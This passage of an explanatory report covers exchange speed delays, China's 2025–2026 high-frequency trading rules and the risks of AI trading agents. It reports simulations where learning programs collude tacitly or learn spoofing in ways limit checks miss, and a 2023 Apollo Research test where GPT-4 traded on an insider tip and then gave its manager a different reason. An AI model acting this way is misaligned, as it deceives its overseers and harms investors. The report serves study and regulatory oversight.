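An average delay of 50 ms would hardly matter to an investor. A bigger problem is that shares trade on many exchanges. If one exchange holds auctions while the others trade continuously, its published price can be up to 100 ms old, and traders may prefer an exchange where they can act at once. An arbitrageur who buys on one exchange and sells on another also risks completing only half the trade. Exchanges could reduce these problems by holding their auctions at the same time, but they would have to agree to do so, and many earn money from co-location and fast data.

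Real auctions offer only partial evidence. The exchange company Cboe has held auctions of up to 100 ms in Europe since 2015, but they run alongside continuous trading, so firms can still race elsewhere. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches every five seconds, fifty times the interval Budish and colleagues suggest, until it changed to continuous trading in March 2020.

### The 350-microsecond delay at IEX

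IEX, a US stock exchange that the SEC approved in 2016, trades continuously but delays every incoming order by 350 µs. Some 300 µs of the delay comes from a coil of about 61 km of optical fibre, and the rest comes from the remaining distance and equipment. IEX delays messages going back to traders by the same amount.

The coil protects against sniping only because IEX does not delay its own price updates. If a cancellation and an order to buy both wait 350 µs, whichever was 5 µs ahead is still 5 µs ahead. But many orders at IEX are pegged, which means that the exchange moves their price as prices elsewhere move. Suppose a hidden order offers to buy at the midpoint between $20.00 and $20.02, and prices on other exchanges drop by two cents. A fast trader immediately sends an order to sell at $20.01. While that order travels through the coil, IEX receives the new prices and lowers the pegged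 order to $19.99, so the trader can no longer sell to it at $20.01.

IEX later added an order type that moves to a less aggressive price when a formula predicts that the market price is about to change. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, sued the SEC for approving it, and a federal appeals court upheld the approval in 2022.

In *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (2018), Edwin Hu found no harm to the wider market and some signs of lower trading costs after IEX became an exchange. IEX differed from its competitors in other ways, such as its fees, so the coil may not be the only reason for these results.

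### Delays that apply to one side

A one-sided delay slows orders that would trade immediately but not a market maker's new quotes or cancellations. Unlike the IEX coil, it protects ordinary quotes, but it also lets a market maker withdraw a price after someone has tried to accept it.

In September 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a random delay of 1 to 3 ms, with an exemption for certain orders that only add to the book. Two studies reached different conclusions about its effect on trading costs across the market. Chen, Foley and colleagues, in *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017), found that these costs rose and that market makers on Alpha avoided unprofitable trades. When an investor sent buy orders to several exchanges at once, the order to Alpha would arrive last, after Alpha's market makers had seen the other purchases. Anderson and colleagues at the Bank of Canada, in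 *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018), found no evidence of an effect on market-wide costs. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, which makes the effect of the delay hard to isolate.

In February 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission rejected Cboe's plan for a one-sided delay of 4 ms because Cboe had not shown that the delay would be fair to traders.

### China's reporting rules and thresholds

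China has imposed reporting duties on traders and made physical changes to their connections. Its rules cover "program trading" at any speed, meaning trading in which a computer generates or sends the orders. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) accepts that this trading helps buyers and sellers find each other. But the CSRC wrote in an explanatory note to its 2024 rules that high-frequency traders have clear advantages over small investors, and that programs with similar strategies can make prices more volatile. Zawya's *China publishes rules to regulate computer driven program trading* reports that the rules took effect on a trial basis in October 2024 and also cover foreign investors.

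The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *程序化交易管理实施细则* (2025), in force since 7 July 2025, requires clients to report to their broker before they first trade by program. A client must disclose where its money comes from, how much it has borrowed, the type and main content of its strategy, its maximum order rate, and the name, version and developer of its software. The broker checks this information and reports to the exchange within five trading days. The exchange then compares the client's trading with the report. The exchange states that accepting a report does not guarantee that the strategy or software is sound.

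An account counts as high-frequency if it sends 300 or more orders and cancellations in one second, or 20,000 or more in one day. Over Shanghai's four-hour trading day, the daily threshold averages only about 1.4 a second, so it also covers programs that never approach 300 a second. The owner of a high-frequency account must report the location of its servers, its test results and its emergency plan. Institutions that use programs only to split up large orders are exempt from these reports. Traders expect regulators to lower the thresholds, according to 21st Century Business Herald (2026).

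The exchange may also charge high-frequency traders extra for messages and cancellations, but the rules leave the amounts to be set later. Simmons & Simmons' *CSRC's New Rules on Programme Trading in China* noted that the exchanges had not published the amounts, and Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that officials had still not raised the fees. China's futures exchanges proposed rules in January 2025 that would stop brokers from refunding high-frequency traders' fees or compensating them in other ways, according to Yicai Global's *China's Futures Exchanges Won't Lower High-Frequency Trading Fees*. If China charges for messages, the Canadian experience suggests that investors may pay part of the cost through wider gaps between buying and selling prices.

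### Moving the servers in 2026

In December 2025, Global Trading's *China HFT crackdown accelerates with potential co-location limits* covered rumours that brokers would have three months to remove clients' equipment from exchanges. Bloomberg's *China clamping down on high-speed traders, removing data servers* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the Shanghai Futures Exchange had told brokers to remove high-speed clients' equipment by the end of February and other clients' by 30 April. The order affected foreign firms, including Citadel Securities, Jane Street and Jump. Reuters' *China curbs 'flash boys' access to exchange data, sources say* (2026) reported that the request came from the CSRC and also covered stock exchanges.

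In June the CSRC's chairman, Wu Qing, promised further measures (Yiu, 2026, *China will enhance regulation of programme trading*). The stock exchanges changed their order connections on 30 June. On the evening of 31 July they closed the local network that had carried market data inside their buildings, according to Cailian Press's *交易所关停局域网行情通道后* (2026). Brokers showed Yicai a notice requiring a round trip of at least 2 ms on every line used for orders or market data (Yicai, 2026, *一柜难求*).

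The effect of the 2 ms delay depends heavily on whether it is a minimum or is added to each line's existing delay. The table compares two firms whose lines would otherwise take 0.05 ms and 0.50 ms.

| | Near firm | Distant firm | Near firm's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.05 ms | 0.50 ms | 0.45 ms |
| 2 ms added to each line | 2.05 ms | 2.50 ms | 0.45 ms |
| Minimum of 2 ms | 2.00 ms | 2.00 ms | None |

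The notice describes a minimum delay, which, if strictly applied, could let a firm 200 km away by cable match one next door to the exchange. But a fund manager told National Business Daily, in *交易所接入规范落地* (2026), that the Shanghai exchange had added 2 ms to its data feed, and Bloomberg's sources also described the futures exchanges' early plans as an added delay.

Trading firms evidently believe that distance still matters. Monthly rent for a standard server rack near the Shanghai exchange's data centre rose from about 7,000 yuan to 10,000 yuan, and one site 3 km away sold out, according to Yicai. A round trip over 3 km of cable takes about 30 µs. Firms are also paying for connections with steadier transmission times, because small fluctuations can determine whose order arrives first when average times are close.

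The effect on investors is not yet clear. Turnover dropped to 2.01 trillion yuan on 3 August, the first trading day after the change, but recovered over the next two days. Some of Cailian Press's sources feared that small companies' shares would become harder to trade, while others said the fastest firms tended to withdraw in a crisis anyway. *Brokers must shift HFT servers after China colocation ban* reported that futures brokers expected little disruption. Several months of data on order books and price gaps would be much better evidence than a few days' turnover.

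| Measure | Best confirmation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties and HFT thresholds for shares | Shanghai Stock Exchange | In force since July 2025 |
| Extra HFT fees for shares | Bloomberg | Allowed, but not imposed by January 2026 |
| Removal of clients' servers | Bloomberg and Reuters, from unnamed sources | Deadlines at the Shanghai Futures Exchange passed in February and April 2026 |
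| Round trip of at least 2 ms | Brokers who received the notice, through Yicai | Local data network closed on 31 July 2026 |

In October 2026, four futures exchanges proposed penalties for breaking program-trading rules, including the rules on server space. Futures Daily's *事关程序化交易！* (2026) lists sanctions ranging from a warning to a market ban. A firm could also face penalties for failing to act in an emergency.

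### What the delays do for human oversight

A person's simplest reaction takes about a quarter of a second, roughly 700 times the delay at IEX and 125 times the Chinese delay. A longer delay of the same kind would not solve the problem either, because a program's orders would arrive later but in the same number, and the command to cancel them would also be delayed.

These delays mainly change which machines win. A source at a leading Chinese quantitative fund told Yicai that leaving the exchange's building would make little difference as long as every competitor left too. All of them would still be faster than ordinary investors.

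China's other measures do more for oversight. Investigators can compare a firm's orders with the strategy it reported, and the Shanghai rules require systems to let a person cancel orders, stop new ones and disconnect the system quickly. The exchange's technical guide of August 2026 describes a coming trading system that will limit the rate of orders. This limit could contain a runaway program, but the new system will also cut the exchange's processing delay to a fiftieth of its present level.

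Batch auctions would slow trading more than a delay would. The fastest firms can respond to a price in 2.83 µs, which in principle allows about 350,000 successive responses in a second. Auctions every 100 ms would allow ten. A chain of ten falling prices, the minimum in Nanex's test for a sub-second crash, would then take about a second, and a circuit breaker could act between auctions. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that auctions would also make such crashes less likely by attracting more orders to the book. *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, a set of slides on the proposal, adds that regulators would find the market simpler to analyse. But people still could not approve individual trades at ten auctions a second. Auctions also would not have prevented the mistakes at Knight and Citigroup, which lasted for many minutes.

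Frequent auctions may help oversight most by leaving trading firms little reason to remove their own safety checks. In continuous trading, a check that takes 10 µs can make a firm lose every close race, even at an exchange that delays all orders equally. The firm in MacKenzie's account removed a check to save time. With an auction every 100 ms, the same 10 µs check would make an order miss the auction about once in 10,000 times.

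## Trading systems that learn and AI agents that trade

Knight's Power Peg, the E-mini seller of May 2010 and Navinder Sarao's program all followed rules that people wrote in advance. But an AI trading agent makes its decisions by learning or reasoning, so even its developers may be unable to explain a particular order. In simulations, learning programs have earned more than they should if they were competing, without communicating with one another. Professional firms still mostly use AI for single tasks inside larger trading systems, and no regulator appears to have adopted a binding rule specifically for agents that trade on their own.

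### Four kinds of trading system

| System | How it reaches a decision | Typical time per decision | Live use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Compares market data with conditions people wrote | Under 0.05 µs to about 6 µs | Widespread, and visible in exchanges' timings |
| Machine-learned prediction | Estimates a price or volume from patterns in past data and passes the estimate to other code | About a microsecond to a few milliseconds, depending on the model's size | Common, according to practitioners |
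| Reinforcement learning | Chooses the actions that earned the most reward in training | Similar to prediction, once trained | Some programs that execute clients' orders, according to the banks that offer them |
| Agent built on a language model | Reads text and data, reasons in words and uses other software to trade | Under a second to several minutes | Small experiments, while professional firms mainly use such models for research and other support |

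A prediction model might estimate a 54% chance that the next price change will be upwards, and ordinary code then decides whether to trade. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a reward such as profit, and gradually favours the actions that have earned the most reward.

Language models are far too slow for high-frequency trading, but an agent could choose the settings of a fast program, such as its position limit or the share of volume it sells. Badly chosen settings made the E-mini program dangerous in 2010, so an agent that chose badly could do similar damage without sending an order itself.

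Much of the evidence on live use comes from the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body through which banks and other market participants agree on good practice. Its *AI in Trading* (February 2026) draws on discussions with members, who most often use AI in small parts of larger systems, for example to forecast prices or recommend a trading venue. FMSB did not know of generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, trading directly. In one illustrative example, a language model turns news into a signal for other models, several steps before any order is placed, because it is too slow to be used later in the process.

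Royal Bank of Canada has offered clients an execution program called Aiden since 2020 and says that it uses reinforcement learning. Language models have also traded real money, though not at professional firms. In autumn 2025, a company called Nof1 gave six of them $10,000 each to trade perpetual futures on Hyperliquid, and four lost money in a little over two weeks. The experiment was far too short to measure skill, but it showed that nothing stops such an agent from trading on an exchange that does not require a broker or a name.

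Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports figures from an October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. About 80% of firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. In answer to another question, 46% reported using agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered all of financial services, so the 2% figure is not specific to trading firms.

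Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her June speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warned that this could change quickly. She cited FMSB's review for the claim about current use, so her speech does not independently confirm the review.

*Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported in late November that traders expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. Traders have an obvious interest in saying so. Their reasons also concern trust more than ability, and firms' trust in agents could grow fast if early users made money.

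### How learning traders can avoid competing

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated speculators who know something about an asset's value that the rest of the market does not. Each speculator is a separate reinforcement-learning program. The programs play an endlessly repeated version of economist Albert Kyle's standard trading game (Yang 2025, discussion slides on the paper). In each round, they send orders without seeing one another's, other investors trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, and the price depends on the total of all orders.

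A simplified example shows what two programs can gain by buying fewer shares. A share trades at €20.00, both programs have correctly valued it at €21.20, and every 100 shares they buy raise the price by 10 cents. Every buyer pays the final price.

| | Program A buys | Program B buys | Final price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 400 | 400 | €20.80 | €160 | €160 |
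| Both hold back | 300 | 300 | €20.60 | €180 | €180 |
| A breaks ranks | 450 | 300 | €20.75 | €202.50 | €135 |

If both hold back, each earns €20 more. The traders on the other side lose €360 between them instead of €320, and the price moves only halfway to the share's true value instead of two thirds of the way. Human traders would normally need an agreement to keep this up, since each can make more in one round by breaking it. Dou and colleagues found that the programs kept their profits above the competitive level without agreement, communication or intent, and that prices became less informative as a result.

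One of the two mechanisms they identified is a price-trigger strategy, in which a program punishes its rival after a suspicious price. If A buys 450 shares, the price is €20.75 instead of €20.60, and B responds by competing fully for the next two rounds. A then earns €522.50 over the three rounds, less than the €540 it would have earned by holding back. Neither program needs an instruction to punish, because each only has to learn that large orders tend to precede poor profits.

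Punishment works only if B can detect A's extra buying from the price. B can easily notice a 15-cent difference if other investors' orders typically move the price by 2 cents, but cannot tell it from chance if they typically move the price by €1. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of this research, the punishment mechanism arises only when price efficiency and the gap between informed and uninformed traders are not too great.

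The other mechanism is a bias in learning, which the review also calls "artificial stupidity", and it persists even in efficient markets. The programs use Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of the value of each action and updates it after every round:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + discounted value of the best next action)

Here α is the learning rate, the weight the program gives to its latest result. In an example of the bias that leaves out future rounds, α is 0.2 and the rival buys 400 shares. On average, an order for 400 shares earns €160 and an order for 300 earns €150. Then other investors happen to buy 1,000 shares in the same round, which raises the price by another €1.

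| Order | Old estimate | Result of the unlucky round | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 shares | €160 | −€240 | €80 |
| 300 shares | €150 | −€150 | €90 |

After one unlucky round with the larger order, the program switches to the smaller one. The low estimate of €80 then stays uncorrected because the program no longer tries the larger order. A lucky round has no such lasting effect, because the program keeps using the order and later results correct the estimate. Larger orders have more variable results, so programs abandon them too often. If both programs develop this bias, each buys 300 shares and earns €180 on average, as successful colluders would, although neither punishes the other.

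### Whether this could happen in real markets

The programs need many rounds to learn. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) simulated two firms setting product prices with a newer learning method. The firms could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. In 36% of simulations, they had learned to punish undercutting enough to make a single-period price cut unprofitable. 50,000 periods would take about 200 years at one decision per trading day, but only about 14 hours at one per second, which is less than two trading days in Frankfurt.

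Fast markets therefore supply enough rounds, but they do not stay the same for that long, because competitors change their programs and news changes what the shares are worth. A real firm also loses money while its program experiments, so it would do much of the training in a simulator, against copies of the program or imitations of its rivals' programs.

Competition from a third firm would also help. In the example above, suppose a third informed trader does what is best for itself while the other two each buy 300 shares. It also buys 300, the price rises to €20.90, and each of the three earns €90. Three competing firms would earn the same amount, so the gain from holding back disappears. However, some parts of the market have few serious competitors, as the speed races on the London Stock Exchange showed.

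Market makers could restrain competition in the same way by keeping a wide gap between their buying and selling prices. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites work by Cont and Xiong in which simulated market makers learned to set gaps wider than the competitive level. All of this evidence comes from simulations and does not show that learning programs have done the same in a real securities market.

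Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, and there was no agreement. That is a fair point about the law, but the harm is the same, since the traders on the other side lose the same €40 with or without one.

### Agents that plan ahead

The simulated programs of 2025 learned from results and did not plan. Two follow-up studies from 2026 are about price bubbles, in which people buy an overpriced asset because they expect to sell it for more. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) summarises both.

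In a single-author study, Dou gave the agents a separate planning module. When many other investors bought simply because prices had risen, the agents settled on strategies that created bubbles and profited from them. An agent that looks one step ahead won't pay €10.20 for a share worth €10, but one that plans two steps ahead will if it expects its purchase to attract followers who push the price to €10.50. Such trading makes crashes more likely, and an agent can adopt it without being instructed to mislead anyone.

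In the other study, by Dou and colleagues, agents with imprecise information sometimes failed to coordinate, which kept prices stable, and sometimes learned to ride a bubble together, which destabilised them. The outcome depended on the market's conditions, so a firm could find an agent harmless in one simulated market and then release it into a different market where it is harmful.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, had raised a similar possibility in April 2025. News Sniffer's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit* quotes the committee's warning that models "might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and act to make such events more likely.

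### Many firms using similar models

Independent mistakes partly cancel out, because one trader buys too much while another buys too little. Traders who rely on the same AI model may make the same mistake at once. If N traders each misjudge their orders by a typical amount σ, and ρ measures how closely their errors are correlated, their combined error is typically

σ × √(N × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

If 100 traders are each typically wrong by 1,000 shares and their errors are independent, their combined error is typically about 10,000 shares. A correlation of only 0.3 between their errors raises that to about 55,000, and identical errors raise it to 100,000. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* makes the same point about market design, noting that an exchange that copes well with random mistakes may not cope with shared ones.

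In a simulation by Aldridge and Krawciw, crowding between two trading agents raised the risk of both suffering heavy losses at once from 39.2% to 79.3%. Their data were synthetic, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but do not measure it in any real market. The closest historical case, from August 2007, is better evidence. According to research by Khandani and Lo that Aldridge and Krawciw describe, one or more large funds sold shares in a hurry, and many funds with similar portfolios but no formal connection lost money. People had designed those strategies, so the danger does not require AI, but AI could make it more common if many firms rent models from the same few suppliers.

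EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised this concern on 16 November. He pointed to traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data. Firms can reduce the overlap by giving a shared model different data, goals and limits, but they cannot see how much overlap remains.

The Bank of England is studying herding among AI trading agents in Project Logos, together with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market, and researchers look for which design features cause them to herd. An experiment like this could reveal a danger that tests at a single firm would miss, provided the simulated agents resemble the ones firms use.

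### What regulators have said

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, discussed what he called deep trading agents in a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, he warned that such agents might collude in ways that evade detection, and that heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons).

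In November 2026 he returned to the dangers, warning that autonomous agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). According to Business Quarter, the committee's November assessment still described the use of agents in systemically important functions as limited. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents illustrated how hard it is to control agents, individually and in groups, though it was not referring specifically to trading.

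Breeden went further than Hall on possible remedies. She suggested considering a market-wide kill switch that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. Such a switch would be difficult to use selectively, because European firms' order records identify the algorithm behind an order but not the AI model it relies on. An authority that found a fault in one popular model could not easily tell which orders to stop. Halting all trading would be simpler but would also stop buyers. Breeden also called it unrealistic to rely on "a human in the loop for all agent actions". This is already unrealistic for programs with fixed rules.

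The CFTC held a public forum on 28 October 2026. EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) describes an agenda with two sessions, one on how advanced AI may affect derivatives markets and the other on whether and how the CFTC's rules should apply when autonomous agents trade for market participants. The agenda did not propose a rule.

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission plans to issue principles-based guidance on AI agents that will keep people accountable and in charge of oversight at every stage of the work, according to Srinivasan (2026), in *SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech adoption*. By early December 2026, none of these three authorities appeared to have issued a binding rule for trading agents. In Europe and Britain, existing duties to test, limit and monitor trading algorithms still apply to these agents.

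### Explaining a model or monitoring its output

European supervisors expect trading algorithms to be explainable, including those that use AI. FMSB argues that there are practical limits to explaining complex models, and that firms should concentrate on monitoring their outputs. It also wants controls on price, order size and position to stay outside the AI, so that the same fault cannot affect both the model and the controls.

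Monitoring works well when a model makes many predictions that staff can soon check. Suppose a model that normally predicts the direction of the next price move correctly 53% of the time has deteriorated to 50%. Staff need about 2,500 independent predictions to detect the change with confidence. A model that makes ten predictions a second produces that many in about four minutes. An agent that makes one investment decision a day would take ten years, so for slow agents with large positions, monitoring results is a poor substitute for understanding the reasons for their decisions.

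Checks on trading limits and profits would miss the restrained trading in Dou and colleagues' simulations. An order for 300 shares is smaller than a competitive one, so it passes every limit, and its profits look excellent. Retraining causes another problem, because a model retrained every month goes through twelve versions between annual reviews. Aldridge and Krawciw argue that this is why governance designed for fixed models fails.

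Explanations also have weaknesses, especially when they come from the agent itself. In 2023 Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, put the language model GPT-4 in charge of a simulated portfolio and gave it an insider tip. In many runs the model traded on the tip and then gave its manager a different reason for the trade. The model is old and the market was simulated, but a supervisor who accepts an agent's own account of its trades is relying on an explanation that may be wrong or dishonest.

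Experiments on the model provide a better explanation. FMSB says that firms should be able to reproduce a model's output under equivalent conditions. If they can, an investigator can rerun the model with one input changed, for example with a news item removed, and see whether it still sends the order. This does not reveal everything inside the model, but it often shows what matters after an accident, which is whether that input led to the order. As with ordinary trading code, the test works only if the firm has kept the old version and its inputs.

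In its review, FMSB sees no clear need for separate AI rules at present, though its members have an interest in avoiding new duties. Its case for independent controls is still strong, because such controls limit the damage from a fault even if nobody understands it. FMSB also accepts that highly autonomous agents would be hard to test under the existing framework.

### Who is liable when nobody intended the conduct

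Suppose a firm trains an agent to buy shares as cheaply as possible. The agent learns that other traders lower their prices when it places a large sell order and cancels it moments later. This is spoofing, except that the firm asked only for good prices and no person meant to mislead anyone. FMSB gives a similar case as an illustrative example of what could go wrong.

Each of the main legal routes requires different proof:

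| Legal route | What the authority must show | Difficulty if the agent learned the conduct |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on spoofing | Someone intended to cancel the order before it traded | No person gave that instruction |
| US ban on price fixing | Competitors agreed | The programs never communicated |
| European and British market abuse rules | The orders gave, or were likely to give, a misleading signal | A civil penalty needs no proof of intent, but honest traders cancel orders too |
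| Rules on testing and controls | The firm's precautions were inadequate | A firm with reasonable precautions may have broken no rule |

At Michael Coscia's spoofing trial, his programmer could testify to what Coscia had asked for. No programmer could give such testimony about a strategy that an agent learned by itself, and the most incriminating thing its developers wrote may be a formula that rewards low prices. Under CFTC guidance from 2013, even reckless conduct does not qualify as spoofing, although the agency can bring civil cases for some other kinds of reckless manipulation.

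*Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), a study of programs that set product prices, finds the same problem in competition law. Its programs reached cartel-like prices by pursuing long-term profit, with no sign that they understood collusion. The study cites a suggestion that authorities focus on tools that make collusion easier, whether or not anyone conspired. For trading, a regulator could ask whether a firm tested its agent against other learning agents and what it did when profits were suspiciously high.

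Intent becomes easier to prove once a firm has been warned. If surveillance staff flag the agent's cancelled orders on Monday and a manager leaves it running on Tuesday, the manager has chosen to let the conduct continue. A firm could avoid such warnings by not monitoring its agents, which is a good reason to require monitoring. FMSB recommends giving every agent two named owners, one for its code and one for its business use, so that a warning reaches someone with the duty to act on it.

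Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies supply parts of one agent. Aldridge and Krawciw describe a hedge fund that trades on news with a language model rented from a vendor. The vendor, which doesn't see the fund's trades, updates the model without the fund's knowledge. The fund's trades change, but no alert sounds because no single part is broken.

Courts may still hold the firm that used the agent responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The customer's claim rested on negligence, which doesn't require intent, and he knew who had misled him. An investor who sold too cheaply because of an agent's cancelled orders would see only the price, not which firm had placed the orders. Even if a regulator later fined the firm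 for poor controls, the fine would not automatically compensate the investor.
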